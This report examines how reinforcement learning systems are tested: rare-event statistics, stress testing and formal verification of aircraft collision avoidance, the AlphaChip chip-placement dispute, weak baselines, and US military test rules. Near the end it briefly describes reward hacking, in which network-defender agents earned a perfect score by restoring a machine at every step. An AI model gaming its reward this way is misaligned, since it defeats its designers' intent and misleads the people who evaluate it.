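These simulations produced enough near-collisions to count. Testers of other systems often see no failures at all, and then need to know how high the failure rate could still be. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

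(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.00

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

Under the rule of three, a tester needs 3 / 0.0001 = 30,000 trials without a failure to support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. A single failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3 / n to about 4.7 / n, so the tester would then need about 47,000 trials.

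The rule gives a bound of about 14% for 21 flights without a failure. The exact equation gives 1 − 0.05<sup>1/21</sup>, or about 13%. The results differ slightly because p is no longer very small. Both assume that every flight used the same software, which was not the case for the X-62A. If a new version flew each time, each version would have one flight without a failure, and its bound would be 95%.

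Flight testing alone would require 300 million hours without a collision to show that mid-air collisions occur less than once per 100 million hours. A hundred aircraft flying day and night would take more than 340 years to log those hours.

The trials must also represent the conditions of use. For example, thirty thousand landings in calm air do not establish a bound on the failure rate in a crosswind.

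### Importance sampling for rare events

Simulation can produce failures sooner if engineers make dangerous conditions more common and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling, the method that evaluators of the AI Clinician used to reweight patient records. Here the engineers choose the new probabilities themselves, so they know the weights exactly. If p(x) is the normal probability of a set of conditions x and q(x) is its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate over n simulations is:

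P<sub>fail</sub> = (1/n) Σ F(x<sub>i</sub>) × p(x<sub>i</sub>) / q(x<sub>i</sub>)

F is 1 if the simulation ends in failure and 0 if it does not.

Suppose a near-collision happens only when a pilot responds very late and the other aircraft turns sharply. These events are independent and each has a 1% chance, so the true rate is 1 in 10,000. The engineers raise both chances to 50%. In 1,000 simulations, about 250 end in a near-collision, each with a weight of (0.01 / 0.5)² = 0.0004. The estimated rate is 250 × 0.0004 / 1,000, which is again 1 in 10,000. This estimate is typically off by about 5%. Ordinary simulation would need more than 3 million encounters to be as accurate.

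The method works best when engineers already have some idea of what causes failures. If another kind of near-collision occurs only when both pilots respond promptly, the altered simulation will produce it less often than the original would, and a small test may miss it.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search for causes of failure that engineers may not have thought of. The agent controls the surroundings of the system under test, such as the movements of other aircraft, and earns rewards for making the system fail. This resembles the attack on KataGo, except that the agent also loses reward for relying on unlikely events. Lee and colleagues give it:

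- a fixed reward if the encounter ends in a near-collision;
- a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft if it does not, which tells the agent how close it came;
- the logarithm of the probability of each disturbance along the way.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the agent earns the most reward by finding the most likely route to a failure. A route that needs one 1-in-100 event scores −4.6 on this part of the reward, and a route that needs three such events scores −13.8.

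The FAA supplied prototypes of ACAS X as compiled programs whose internal state the testers could not see. The search therefore chose the simulator's random seeds, which testers could replay to reproduce any failure. The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Ordinary simulation of the two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time.

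Neither figure is a failure rate, because the encounters started in positions likely to lead to trouble and the search then picked the pilots' most dangerous plausible movements. Many of the failures involved pilots who climbed or dived unusually fast, or who at first did the opposite of what the system advised. One finding pointed to a flaw in the system itself. Aircraft coordinate climbs and descents in pairs, so when three aircraft meet, they can all receive conflicting instructions and fail to separate vertically. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it.

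Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which one system failed and the other did not. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 near-collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with TCAS. ACAS X warns later to avoid unnecessary alerts, which can leave too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. A system that is safer overall can therefore still fail where its predecessor did not, and this kind of search gives developers specific cases to examine.

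### How well fuzzing finds failures

Fuzzing, a related method from software testing, runs a program on many automatically generated inputs to make it fail. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzing methods with purely random testing. The tasks included a simulated two-legged robot and a self-driving car in a detailed traffic simulator, but no aircraft. Each method had 12 hours, and the table gives averages over five repetitions.

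| Method | How it chooses situations | Robot failures found | Car failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | Concentrates on situations where small changes strongly affect the reward | 11,945 | 291 |
| Random testing | Picks them at random | 8,026 | 157 |
| QDFuzz | Looks for failures that differ in behaviour | 7,330 | 195 |
| G-Model | Generates situations unlike normal ones | 1,050 | 188 |
| CureFuzz | Favours unfamiliar situations | 1,000 | 140 |
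| SeqDivFuzz | Stops tests that resemble earlier ones | 97 | 77 |

Random testing beat four of the five specialised methods on the robot, largely because it ran more tests in the time available. On the car it came fourth, but several methods' results varied so much between repetitions that the ranking is uncertain. Kang and colleagues excluded impossible situations by counting a failure only if a second, more robust policy succeeded in the same situation. This rule also excludes any avoidable failure that both policies share.

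The methods found failures from almost entirely different starting situations, so finding no failures with one of them is weak evidence of safety. The method that found the most failures also tended to find ones that were similar to each other. A buyer who compares suppliers by the number of failures found could therefore favor one that keeps finding similar failures.

Kang and colleagues then retrained the robot's policy on the failures from each method. When they used QDFuzz's failures, QDFuzz found 42% fewer failures than before, but MDPFuzz found 31% more. Retraining on failures from random testing raised the failure rate in 1,000 separate random situations from 1.6% to 2.6%. Only retraining on SeqDivFuzz's failures produced a policy that did better against every method. As with the patches to KataGo, testers need to check a repaired policy with methods that were not used in the repair.

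### Proofs about ACAS Xu

Testing covers only the inputs tried, while formal verification can cover every input in a stated range. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) applied formal verification to an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones to turn left or right. The system's original table needed more than 2 gigabytes of memory, a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so engineers replaced it with 45 small neural networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes. However, a network can give wrong advice for inputs that lie between the ones the engineers tested.

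Each network has 300 units called ReLUs. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. For example, engineers might want to prove that a network with a single ReLU, which calculates y = max(0, x − 1), never outputs more than 1 when x is between 0 and 2. If x is below 1, the ReLU is off and y is 0. If x is 1 or more, the ReLU is on and y is x − 1, which is at most 1. These two cases cover every input in the range, so the property holds.

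With 300 ReLUs there are 2<sup>300</sup> combinations of on and off, far too many to check separately. The Reluplex program looks for an input that violates the property and splits the problem into cases only when it has to. If it can rule out every case, no such input exists. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties:

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The network never reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead (two properties) | 42 for each | Proved for all |
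| "Clear of conflict" scores below a set threshold, where lower is better, when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice in similar conditions | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| The network advises "strong right" when an aircraft is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved |
| The network never advises a strong turn when the aircraft are far apart vertically | 1 | No answer in time |
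| After "weak left", the network repeats it or reports "clear of conflict" when the aircraft are far apart vertically | 1 | False |
| Three other checks for consistent advice | 1 for each | Proved |

The last failure was a real discrepancy between a network and the original table, and the engineers planned to correct it by retraining. The written property was wrong for the third row, where the 35 failures turned out to be acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice.

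An earlier certification method had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. If none had revealed a fault, the rule of three would support a fault rate below 2 per million in similar encounters, but the simulations could not rule out faulty inputs. The proofs can rule them out for the properties they cover, although Katz and colleagues acknowledge that Reluplex does not strictly guarantee its answers because it rounds numbers as it calculates.

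The proofs also cover only one decision at a time, so they do not show that a drone following the advice will avoid a collision. *Reluplex* suggests addressing this by combining its method with a separate analysis of flight paths. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that the method can check only properties that engineers can write as linear combinations of variables, which excludes some requirements.

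### Dependence on the encounter model

Every failure rate from simulation depends on assumptions about how people and aircraft behave. Standard tests of ACAS Xa assume that pilots respond to the first advisory after five seconds and then follow it exactly. To allow for pilots who do not respond, evaluators combine two sets of simulations:

P<sub>R</sub> = R × P<sub>100</sub> + (1 − R) × P<sub>0</sub>

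R is the probability that pilots respond, P<sub>100</sub> is the near-collision rate when both pilots always respond, and P<sub>0</sub> is the rate when one of them does not. Suppose P<sub>100</sub> is 1 in 10,000 and P<sub>0</sub> is 20 in 10,000. The combined rate is then 2.9 in 10,000 if R is 90%, and 8.2 in 10,000 if R is 62%.

The 62% estimate, which the Dutch study cites, comes from an analysis of 80,955 advisories to climb or descend near large American airports, excluding parallel approaches. A survey of pilots suggested that they fail to follow only about 11% of advisories, so the right value is uncertain. The formula also leaves out encounters in which neither pilot responds.

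When the Dutch researchers directly simulated sensor errors and differences in pilot response, they often found higher near-collision rates than the conventional method had estimated. That method underestimated the risk more for ACAS Xa than for TCAS, so its comparisons tended to favor ACAS Xa, the newer system. A pilot's failure to respond added far more risk than using one system instead of the other.

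Running more simulations does not correct a wrong assumption. EUROCONTROL based its encounter model on just over 12 million flight hours of radar data, mostly from 2015 and 2016. The simulations covered the equivalent of 2,500 times as many hours, but they contain little information about real traffic beyond those recordings. By the rule of three, a kind of encounter that never occurred in the recorded hours could still occur as often as once every 4 million hours, which is 25 times the mid-air collision rate that Kuchar and Drumm report.

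Civil aviation has no enemy who deliberately creates unlikely encounters, but its traffic changes over time. EUROCONTROL did not explicitly model future operations, and it recommended monitoring ACAS Xa in service for risks absent from the simulated encounters.

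## Google's chip-placement dispute and how a policymaker should weigh a claim

Outsiders could search ACAS X for failures because the FAA gave them prototypes. Policymakers more often have to judge a company's claim about its own product while the company keeps the most important data confidential. For example, researchers have argued since 2021 about Google's claim that reinforcement learning can lay out computer chips at least as well as engineers can.

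### The claim

Engineers design a large chip as dozens of separate blocks. A block may contain a few hundred large components called macros, most of them memory, and millions of tiny logic gates called standard cells. The positions of the macros affect wire length, power use and how long signals take to arrive. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) presented a program, later named AlphaChip, that lays out a block in under six hours. The paper described the results as "superior or comparable" to those of engineers, who need months.

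Each layout is one episode. AlphaChip places the macros on a grid one at a time, largest first, and a conventional program then fits in the standard cells. Only at that point does the agent receive a reward:

R = −Wirelength − λ × Congestion − γ × Density

Congestion measures how crowded the wire routes are, density measures how tightly the components are packed, and λ and γ are weights. Wirelength, congestion and density are all quick estimates. Commercial design software assesses a layout much more thoroughly but can take up to 72 hours, which is too slow for training on tens of thousands of layouts. Researchers call the weighted sum of the three estimates the proxy cost. It is the reward with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

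AlphaChip first trained for 48 hours on 20 blocks from Google's AI chips, called TPUs, a stage known as pre-training. It then trained for up to six hours on each of five new blocks. On three of the five, layouts from an academic program called RePlAce broke the limits on timing or congestion. Compared with layouts by Google's engineers, AlphaChip's layouts had a smaller worst timing violation (a signal arriving later than the chip allows) on all five blocks, but a larger total timing violation on three and slightly higher power use on two.

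Mirhoseini and colleagues ran AlphaChip and RePlAce themselves and got the figures for the human layouts from Google's chip team. They kept the details of the five blocks confidential. Google released code in January 2022, but supplied two parts only as compiled programs and did not release the TPU blocks, so nobody outside the company could repeat the main comparison.

### The first outside test and Google's reply

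Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego, reviewed the paper for *Nature* and wrote an accompanying commentary. In *For the Record*, he says the commentary invited others to replicate the work. His own group then tried, testing Google's code on three public chip designs, each in two manufacturing technologies (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*). Commercial software and simulated annealing, a much older method, both did better than AlphaChip.

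Simulated annealing starts with any complete layout and repeatedly moves or swaps macros. It keeps every change that lowers the cost. It also keeps some that raise the cost, so that it does not get stuck in a mediocre layout. In the standard version, the probability of keeping a change that raises the cost by ΔC is e<sup>−ΔC/T</sup>. The "temperature" T falls during the run, so the program becomes steadily less likely to keep changes that raise the cost.

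Google's researchers objected that this was not their method. In March 2023, The Register reported their first answer, that a learning method will of course do worse if it cannot learn from experience. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) set out the full case in *That Chip Has Sailed*. The table compares the original set-up with the two outside tests, the second of which appeared after this reply.

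| | Google, 2021 | Outside test, 2023 | Outside test, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 48 hours on 20 TPU blocks | None | Google's released network, pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks |
| Graphics processors | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Programs collecting experience | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Training on each new design | Up to 6 hours | 200 rounds | Up to 400 rounds |
| Chip technology | Below 7 nanometres | 45 and 12 nanometres | 45, 12 and 7 nanometres |
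| Main test designs | Five confidential TPU blocks | Three public designs | The same three, plus Google's public example and enlarged copies |

Goldie and colleagues point to a public design called Ariane, on which an untrained policy took 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one achieved in six. They also complain that the San Diego group did not share the input files for its own tests despite more than ten requests. The group could partly defend leaving out pre-training, because Google's instructions for Ariane described results without it as comparable or better. Even so, the 2023 test omitted a central part of the method, and a reader at the time could not tell whether including it would have changed the outcome.

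Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, criticized the original paper itself, objecting that the six-hour figure excluded pre-training, that nobody knew how skilled the human designers were or how hard they had tried, and that five blocks were too few for such noisy measurements. The last objection has some merit. In nine later runs of AlphaChip on one public design, the worst timing violation had a standard deviation of about 30 picoseconds, while AlphaChip's advantage over the engineers was 16 picoseconds or less on three of Google's five blocks. This comparison is rough because the designs differ. If AlphaChip and the engineers were equally good, AlphaChip would win on all five blocks only one time in 32, but outsiders do not know how Google chose those five.

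The dispute also became personal, in ways that do not help an outsider judge how good the layouts are. Google dismissed a researcher who had challenged the work, and he sued, alleging fraud. Goldie and colleagues quote a sworn statement by a Google investigator that the researcher had admitted having no evidence of fraud. They add that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and that his article relied on two critical studies without disclosing that he had co-written one of them.

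### A second test, with pre-training

In 2024 Google released a pre-trained network, which allowed a fairer test. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2025) used it on the three public designs, each in three technologies, for nine cases in all. They also improved their simulated annealing, which now ran 80 searches at once and, at nine points, replaced them all with copies of the best eight.

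The group first checked that it was running AlphaChip properly. On Google's public version of Ariane, its pre-trained AlphaChip reached a proxy cost of 0.761, better than the 0.787 in Google's reference results.

Across the nine cases, simulated annealing needed less wire than the pre-trained AlphaChip in seven and had a lower proxy cost in six. AlphaChip had the smaller total timing violation in more than half. On the two larger designs, human experts generally beat it. These are the results for one of them, a processor called BlackParrot, in the 45-nanometre technology:

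| Method | Wire (metres) | Total timing violation (nanoseconds) | Proxy cost | Computing (CPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, no pre-training | 47.8 | 1,203 | 1.057 | 19,068 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 33.2 | 1,486 | 0.970 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 28.9 | 3,013 | 0.878 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 26.9 | 868 | 1.151 | 0.3 |
| Human expert | 25.9 | 322 | 1.263 | Not applicable |
| Commercial software | 23.1 | 356 | 1.024 | 2.6 |

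Pre-training cut the amount of wire AlphaChip used by 31%, so Google was right that the 2023 test had put AlphaChip at a disadvantage. But every rival still used less wire, and the rival programs needed far less computing. Pre-training mattered even more on a design with 532 macros, where AlphaChip failed to learn without it. With pre-training, AlphaChip succeeded after 189 hours, but simulated annealing took ten hours and used 12% less wire.

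The table also shows why the two sides could disagree about RePlAce. The pre-trained AlphaChip had a lower proxy cost than RePlAce in all nine cases, but RePlAce needed less wire in six. AlphaChip is better than RePlAce at the score it trains on, and that score is a poor guide to the finished chip. Cheng and colleagues measured how poor with Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

The correlation here is the share of layout pairs that two measures put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. For 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane, the correlation between proxy cost and final wirelength was 0.40, so the two agreed on about 70% of pairs. For total timing violation it was 0.09, or agreement on about 55% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. Goldie and colleagues had responded to an earlier version of this finding by saying that machine learning often trains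 on weakly correlated scores. They also objected that the calculation covered only layouts with a low proxy cost, a restriction that does tend to weaken a correlation.

The evidence favors Google on one disputed point, whether AlphaChip benefited from component positions that commercial software had already suggested. Critics suspected that it did, and the 2023 test seemed to confirm this. But Google's results were no worse when it repeated its method without those positions on one TPU block, and removing them made little difference in the 2025 test.

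Google had also complained that the 2023 test used commercial software newer than AlphaChip. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran the 2019 version of that software on the 7-nanometre Ariane design, and its layout still needed 13% less wire than the pre-trained AlphaChip's.

The second test does not fully reproduce Google's conditions. It used eight graphics processors, half as many as Google, although the group cites an earlier Google paper to argue that eight are enough. On one design, the group ran simulated annealing with ten different seeds, but it varied AlphaChip's seed only for the version without pre-training. The public designs may also differ from the TPU blocks used to pre-train the released network, so AlphaChip could still perform well on Google's chips even if its results on other chips are unremarkable.

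### What an outsider could conclude at each date

| Date | What became public | What an outsider could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | The *Nature* paper, without code or test blocks | Google has a promising method, but nobody else can check that it beats the alternatives |
| January 2022 | Most of the code | Others can test the method on their own designs, but cannot repeat Google's comparison |
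| Early 2023 | The first outside test | Without pre-training, AlphaChip loses to older methods on older technologies |
| September 2023 | A warning from *Nature* that the claims are in question | The journal takes the doubts seriously, but there are no new data |
| Late 2024 | *Nature*'s addendum, the pre-trained network, Markov's article and Google's reply | *Nature* stands by the paper, and outsiders can at last test the complete method |
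| December 2025 | A journal's acceptance of the second outside test | AlphaChip is not generally better than older methods on public designs, and its quality on TPUs remains unknown |

*Nature* withdrew Kahng's commentary when it published its warning. Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023) reports that Kahng's assessment had changed. A year later, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi gave what is still a fair summary where TPUs are concerned. He told Communications of the ACM, in *Updates Spark Uproar*, that "people cannot say the claims are wrong" but that Google could have published results on public benchmarks.

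Researchers have meanwhile moved on to changing the method. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises AlphaChip for learning inefficiently and argues for learning the reward from human experts' layouts.

### Four kinds of evidence

Both sides can point to peer review. *Nature* reviewed the original paper twice, the second time after the complaints. Goldie and colleagues quote a *Nature* editor as concluding that "there is little that actually needs correcting". An engineering journal then accepted a paper that reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Reviewers can catch unclear methods and unsupported reasoning, but they seldom rerun the experiments, so their approval is only a reason to take a claim seriously.

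Released code lets reviewers check what a method does against its published description. Cheng and colleagues found that the code linked components only if a wire joined them directly, whereas the paper described a calculation based on the number of storage elements between them. But reviewers cannot reproduce the original result from the code without the original data. Google also kept changing the program, so a test applies only to the version tested.

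Independent replication carries more weight, depending on how separate the second team is from the first. A second team at Google rewrote AlphaChip and got the same results, which makes a programming error unlikely, but that team had the same employer and the same confidential data. Cheng and colleagues had no stake in AlphaChip's success, though Kahng had helped to write RePlAce. Other academics have since reproduced their simulated annealing results. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published outside reproduction of Google's claims. A failed replication can mean that the original claim was wrong or that the second team did something differently, which is why the check against Google's own reference score was valuable.

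Google's best evidence may be commercial use. It manufactured chips with 10 AlphaChip layouts in one TPU generation, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that the chip company MediaTek extended the method for its own products. A company is unlikely to risk a multibillion-dollar product to support a research paper, so the layouts must be good enough to manufacture, but adoption does not show that they were the best available. Google's engineers could check each layout before manufacture, and Google has not said how many they rejected.

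A blind comparison in May 2020 addresses the question more directly. Engineers ranked anonymous layouts of 20 TPU blocks, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 to 4 with three ties, and another by 15 to 1 with four ties. The test was sensible and used the right chips, but Google says its software licences prevent it from publishing the details, so outsiders can't check the results. An independent referee with access to the blocks could repeat the comparison without making them public.

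### Convenient comparators

Secrecy is one obstacle, and misleading published comparisons can be another. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, re-examined three influential systems that use reinforcement learning to manage cloud computing. They predicted in advance that delayed data, unusual workloads and hostile inputs would harm the learned systems more than their rivals. Seven of the nine predictions failed, but examining the rivals cast doubt on whether this result favored reinforcement learning.

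One learned system decides how many copies of a service to run. When its data arrived ten seconds late, it beat the simple controller supplied with its simulator by 965 cost units. Khilji and colleagues then replaced that controller with one equivalent to the standard in Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run such services. The learned system's advantage fell to 23 units, and it lost to the new controller in the other three conditions. The simple controller had been overreacting to old data by repeatedly adding and removing copies.

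A second system, Decima, schedules computing jobs. Its developers reported a 21% improvement, but nobody can reconstruct that comparison from the released code. Against the best conventional method in that code, the improvement was 3.0%. Yet Decima also beat a stronger scheduler that Khilji and colleagues wrote, in all four conditions they tried. A system may therefore perform well even if the comparison originally used to support it was weak.

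Khilji and colleagues blame publication incentives, because researchers can publish a gain over whichever rival is easiest to run, and reviewers seldom ask for a comparison with the one operators use. This is plausible and fits the understated baselines in research on language models. But the study measured the effect of changing the comparator, not how reviewers or authors make decisions, and two of its three systems come from overlapping teams.

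### RAND on military command

Chip layout is a forgiving use of reinforcement learning, since engineers can inspect every layout and discard the bad ones. A commander in battle may have only minutes to judge a plan and no way to test it. Bunch, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems*, a study for the research organisation RAND, considered whether the US Department of Defense could use reinforcement learning for command at the level of a whole military operation. They recommend starting with narrow uses, for four reasons:

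- The department lacks specialists and struggles to keep them, because companies pay more.
- Larger applications need more data and bigger simulations, possibly more than the department can provide.
- People are reluctant to trust decisions they cannot follow. This limits the method to processes that humans already carry out and can evaluate.
- The literature offers remedies for individual problems, but Bunch and colleagues found none that solved all the problems of a broad application together.

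The study also advises the department to establish what advantage reinforcement learning has over existing technology before relying on it. The study is an expert assessment rather than an experiment, and money or new suppliers could quickly make its points about staff and data outdated. The third point is likely to last longer. Without a way to tell good plans from bad ones, nobody can measure how often the system produces bad ones.

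When a system has a narrow use, testers can cover more of the situations it will meet and compare it with people doing the same job. A narrow use is still not automatically safe, since a small program that controls a weapon can do great harm.

### Questions for a policymaker

1. Who ran the test? Google ran both AlphaChip and RePlAce in the original comparison. When an outside group ran them on public designs, RePlAce usually needed less wire.
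2. What did they compare it with? The cloud controller lost nearly all of its largest advantage when it faced a rival like the one operators use. The right comparison is with the system now in service, set up by people who know how to run it.
3. How many runs did they do? In nine runs on the same design, AlphaChip's total timing violation varied from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. One good result could have come from either end of such a range.
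4. In which conditions? Decima did far better than a simple rival with long delays in its data, but lost to it when the delay setting was a quarter as large.
5. What did they withhold, and from whom? Google withheld its TPU blocks, and Goldie and colleagues say the San Diego group withheld input files. A supplier with good reasons for secrecy can still let a trusted third party run the test.
6. Who gains from the answer? In the chip dispute, Google was promoting its own products, Markov worked for a competitor and Kahng had helped to write a rival program. An interest does not refute a result, but it shows where to look for a second opinion.

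### The cost of asking for too much

A policymaker who demands an answer to every question may keep a worse system in use. Goldie and colleagues say that Google's chip team took a long time to trust AlphaChip's layouts, even after the layouts were beating those of human experts on the team's own measures. They consider that caution reasonable, since the team had to avoid unnecessary risks. If their account is right, though, the delay left some chips worse than they could have been. In medicine or air safety, a similar delay can lead to deaths.

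To weigh the two risks, suppose a new system will be in use for 60 months. Compared with present practice, it saves 10 lives a month if it works and causes 20 more deaths a month if it doesn't. A further test would show whether it works, but nobody can use the system until the test ends.

If the system has a 70% chance of working, using it immediately saves 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 life a month on average, or 60 in total. Testing it for t months and then using it only if it works saves an average of 0.7 × 10 × (60 − t) lives. A six-month test therefore saves 378 lives, and any test shorter than about 51 months saves more than immediate use.

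If earlier evidence has raised the chance to 95%, immediate use saves 510 lives on average. Testing first for t months saves an average of 9.5 × (60 − t) lives, which is fewer than 510 if the test takes longer than about six months. A two-year trial would therefore be harmful here, although it would be prudent in the first case.

The example assumes that nobody would notice a failure and withdraw the system. Where failures show up quickly and operators can go back to the old method, early small-scale use risks less and also provides evidence. If one failure could start a war or bring down an airliner, the possible loss is far larger and a longer delay is easier to justify. The current method needs the same scrutiny, because a new system with a known failure rate may be a better choice than an old one whose failures nobody has counted.

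## Military and aviation test rules that leave reinforcement learning out

Military and aviation authorities set rules for the evidence a system needs before people use it, but several of the newest rules for AI leave out reinforcement learning. The clearest example is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out how the US military should carry out operational tests of AI. These tests examine the whole system, with its real users, in conditions like those of actual use.

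The manual took effect on 9 December 2024. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because test procedures are most mature for that type of AI. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or "other advanced types of AI". The department intends to update the manual when test procedures for these types mature.

That had not happened by July 2026, when the Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still showed the original version with no changes. The department had issued a new manual on cyber testing in February, so its work on test rules had not stopped. "Department of War" is a secondary name for the Department of Defense, used under an executive order of September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

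### What the manual demands of other AI systems

The manual divides a model's data into four sets:

| Data set | Use | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the model | Developers and testers |
| Validation | Helps developers choose settings during training | Developers and testers |
| Test | Measures the finished model | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Measures performance in realistic military conditions | Testers only |

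The independent test set must not share any examples with the other three. It must draw on existing military scenarios, allow for faulty inputs, and include conditions unlike those in training. Testers may also enlarge it over time. Keeping it from the developers matters because they could otherwise tune a model to it, even unintentionally. Such tuning may be one reason some language models gained far more on an older mathematics competition than on a newer one.

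Many of the other requirements would suit a policy trained by reinforcement learning equally well. Testers must examine the model inside the complete system and consider whether compressing it or moving it to other hardware changes its behavior. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, a different graphics processor turned a win into a loss. Test plans must also account for the possibility that repeated training on the same data may produce different models. Live-fire testing, which examines how well a system survives attack and how much damage its weapons do, must include attempts to deceive the model or corrupt its data.

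Testers also have to assess whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice and react when it does something unexpected. Test organisations are supposed to help write the contracts so that they get access to the developer's training data, settings and trained model. After deployment, a monitoring plan has to identify changes that call for new tests, and testers should support ways to return to an earlier version if performance drops.

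These requirements are demanding, but the manual sets no minimum number of trials or maximum failure rate, so each programme has to choose its own. Unless someone checks those numbers, a programme could follow every procedure and still run too few trials to rule out a dangerous failure rate.

### Why reinforcement learning does not fit easily

The manual requires test strategies to include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, which apply only when every input has a correct answer. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 images, of which 100 show a tank. It labels 90 images as showing a tank, 80 of them correctly. Its precision is 80/90, or 89%, and its recall is 80/100, or 80%. It also correctly labels 890 images as having no tank, so its accuracy is (80 + 890)/1,000, or 97%.

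Testers can't score a fighter agent's left turn this way, because whether the turn was right depends on what the opponent does next and what the agent does after that.

Withholding test data is also harder, because a policy's own actions determine which situations it meets. Testers would have to withhold whole scenarios, simulator settings and opponents. This is possible in principle, and researchers did something similar when they tested KataGo's defences by training new attackers that the defended program had never faced. But testers would also have to show that the simulator was accurate and that the withheld opponents were strong enough, and the manual has no agreed procedure for doing either in reinforcement learning.

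Excluding a training method also means that the manual can cover only part of a system. A drone might recognise objects with a network trained on labelled images and steer with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The manual covers the image network but not the steering policy. It still requires testers to evaluate how a system's models work together, but does not explain how to do this when one of them is outside its scope.

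### What still binds such a system

Weapons covered by the exclusion must still undergo some testing. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the original 2012 policy, applies regardless of how developers trained the system. A senior panel must review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it.

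At the first review, the panel must check that:

- commanders and operators will be able to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force;
- the weapon will finish an attack within the time the commander intended, ask for new orders or stop;
- the design and the plans for using it account for the risk to people and objects that are not targets;
- the test plans can establish reliability in realistic conditions, including possible action by an enemy, to a degree that matches the possible consequences of a mistaken attack.

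The last requirement is close to what a policy claim needs, because it ties the amount of evidence to the harm a failure could do and includes opponents. But it doesn't specify a method, so the panel has to judge whether a test plan is adequate without the detailed procedures that 5000.101 provides for supervised learning.

The Department of Defense also left large groups of systems out of the directive, including cyberspace capabilities and unarmed platforms. Combined with the gap in the manual, this produces some surprising results:

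| System | AI test manual | Autonomous weapons directive |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon that uses a network trained on labelled images | Applies | Applies |
| Autonomous armed aircraft flown by a policy trained by reinforcement learning | Excludes the policy | Applies |
| Unarmed reconnaissance drone flown by such a policy | Excludes the policy | Does not apply |
| Computer network defender trained by reinforcement learning | Excludes the policy | Does not apply |

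An agent that can shut down a headquarters' computers during a battle could therefore fall outside both documents.

General test rules still apply to any of the four systems that is part of a programme they cover. Federal law prevents a major weapons programme from moving beyond low-rate production until it has completed initial operational testing. Other manuals issued the same day as 5000.101 cover operational testing of software and validation of simulators. The simulator rules are especially relevant because most agents get nearly all their experience in simulation. A small software project outside the major programmes may face much lighter scrutiny.

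In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive by 3 September and yearly reviews after that, so a supplier has to check which version applies to its system. The memorandum also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. These methods could cover reinforcement learning, but the memorandum does not mention it, and officials will publish the methods only "where appropriate".

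### The 2025 guidebooks

The Department of Defense has also published two non-binding guidebooks for testers. The first is the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025). Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building a system, so testers can find faults before they become expensive to fix.

This guidebook does discuss reinforcement learning, though it leaves a fuller treatment to later editions. It lists automated defensive weapons and electronic warfare among the uses for reinforcement learning, only two months after the department excluded the method from its operational test manual. It also gives developmental testers the task of looking for reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers did not want. The network defenders did this when they earned a perfect score by restoring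 a machine at every step.

Its most useful advice concerns the difference between average and worst-case performance. Military testers often use design of experiments, a method in which they measure a system at selected points and estimate its performance between them. This suits most physical systems because their behaviour usually changes gradually, and engineers know where to expect exceptions, such as near the speed of sound. A learned model, however, can react sharply to a tiny change in its input, so its failures may lie scattered through the middle of the operating envelope, the range of conditions for which testers have approved the system.

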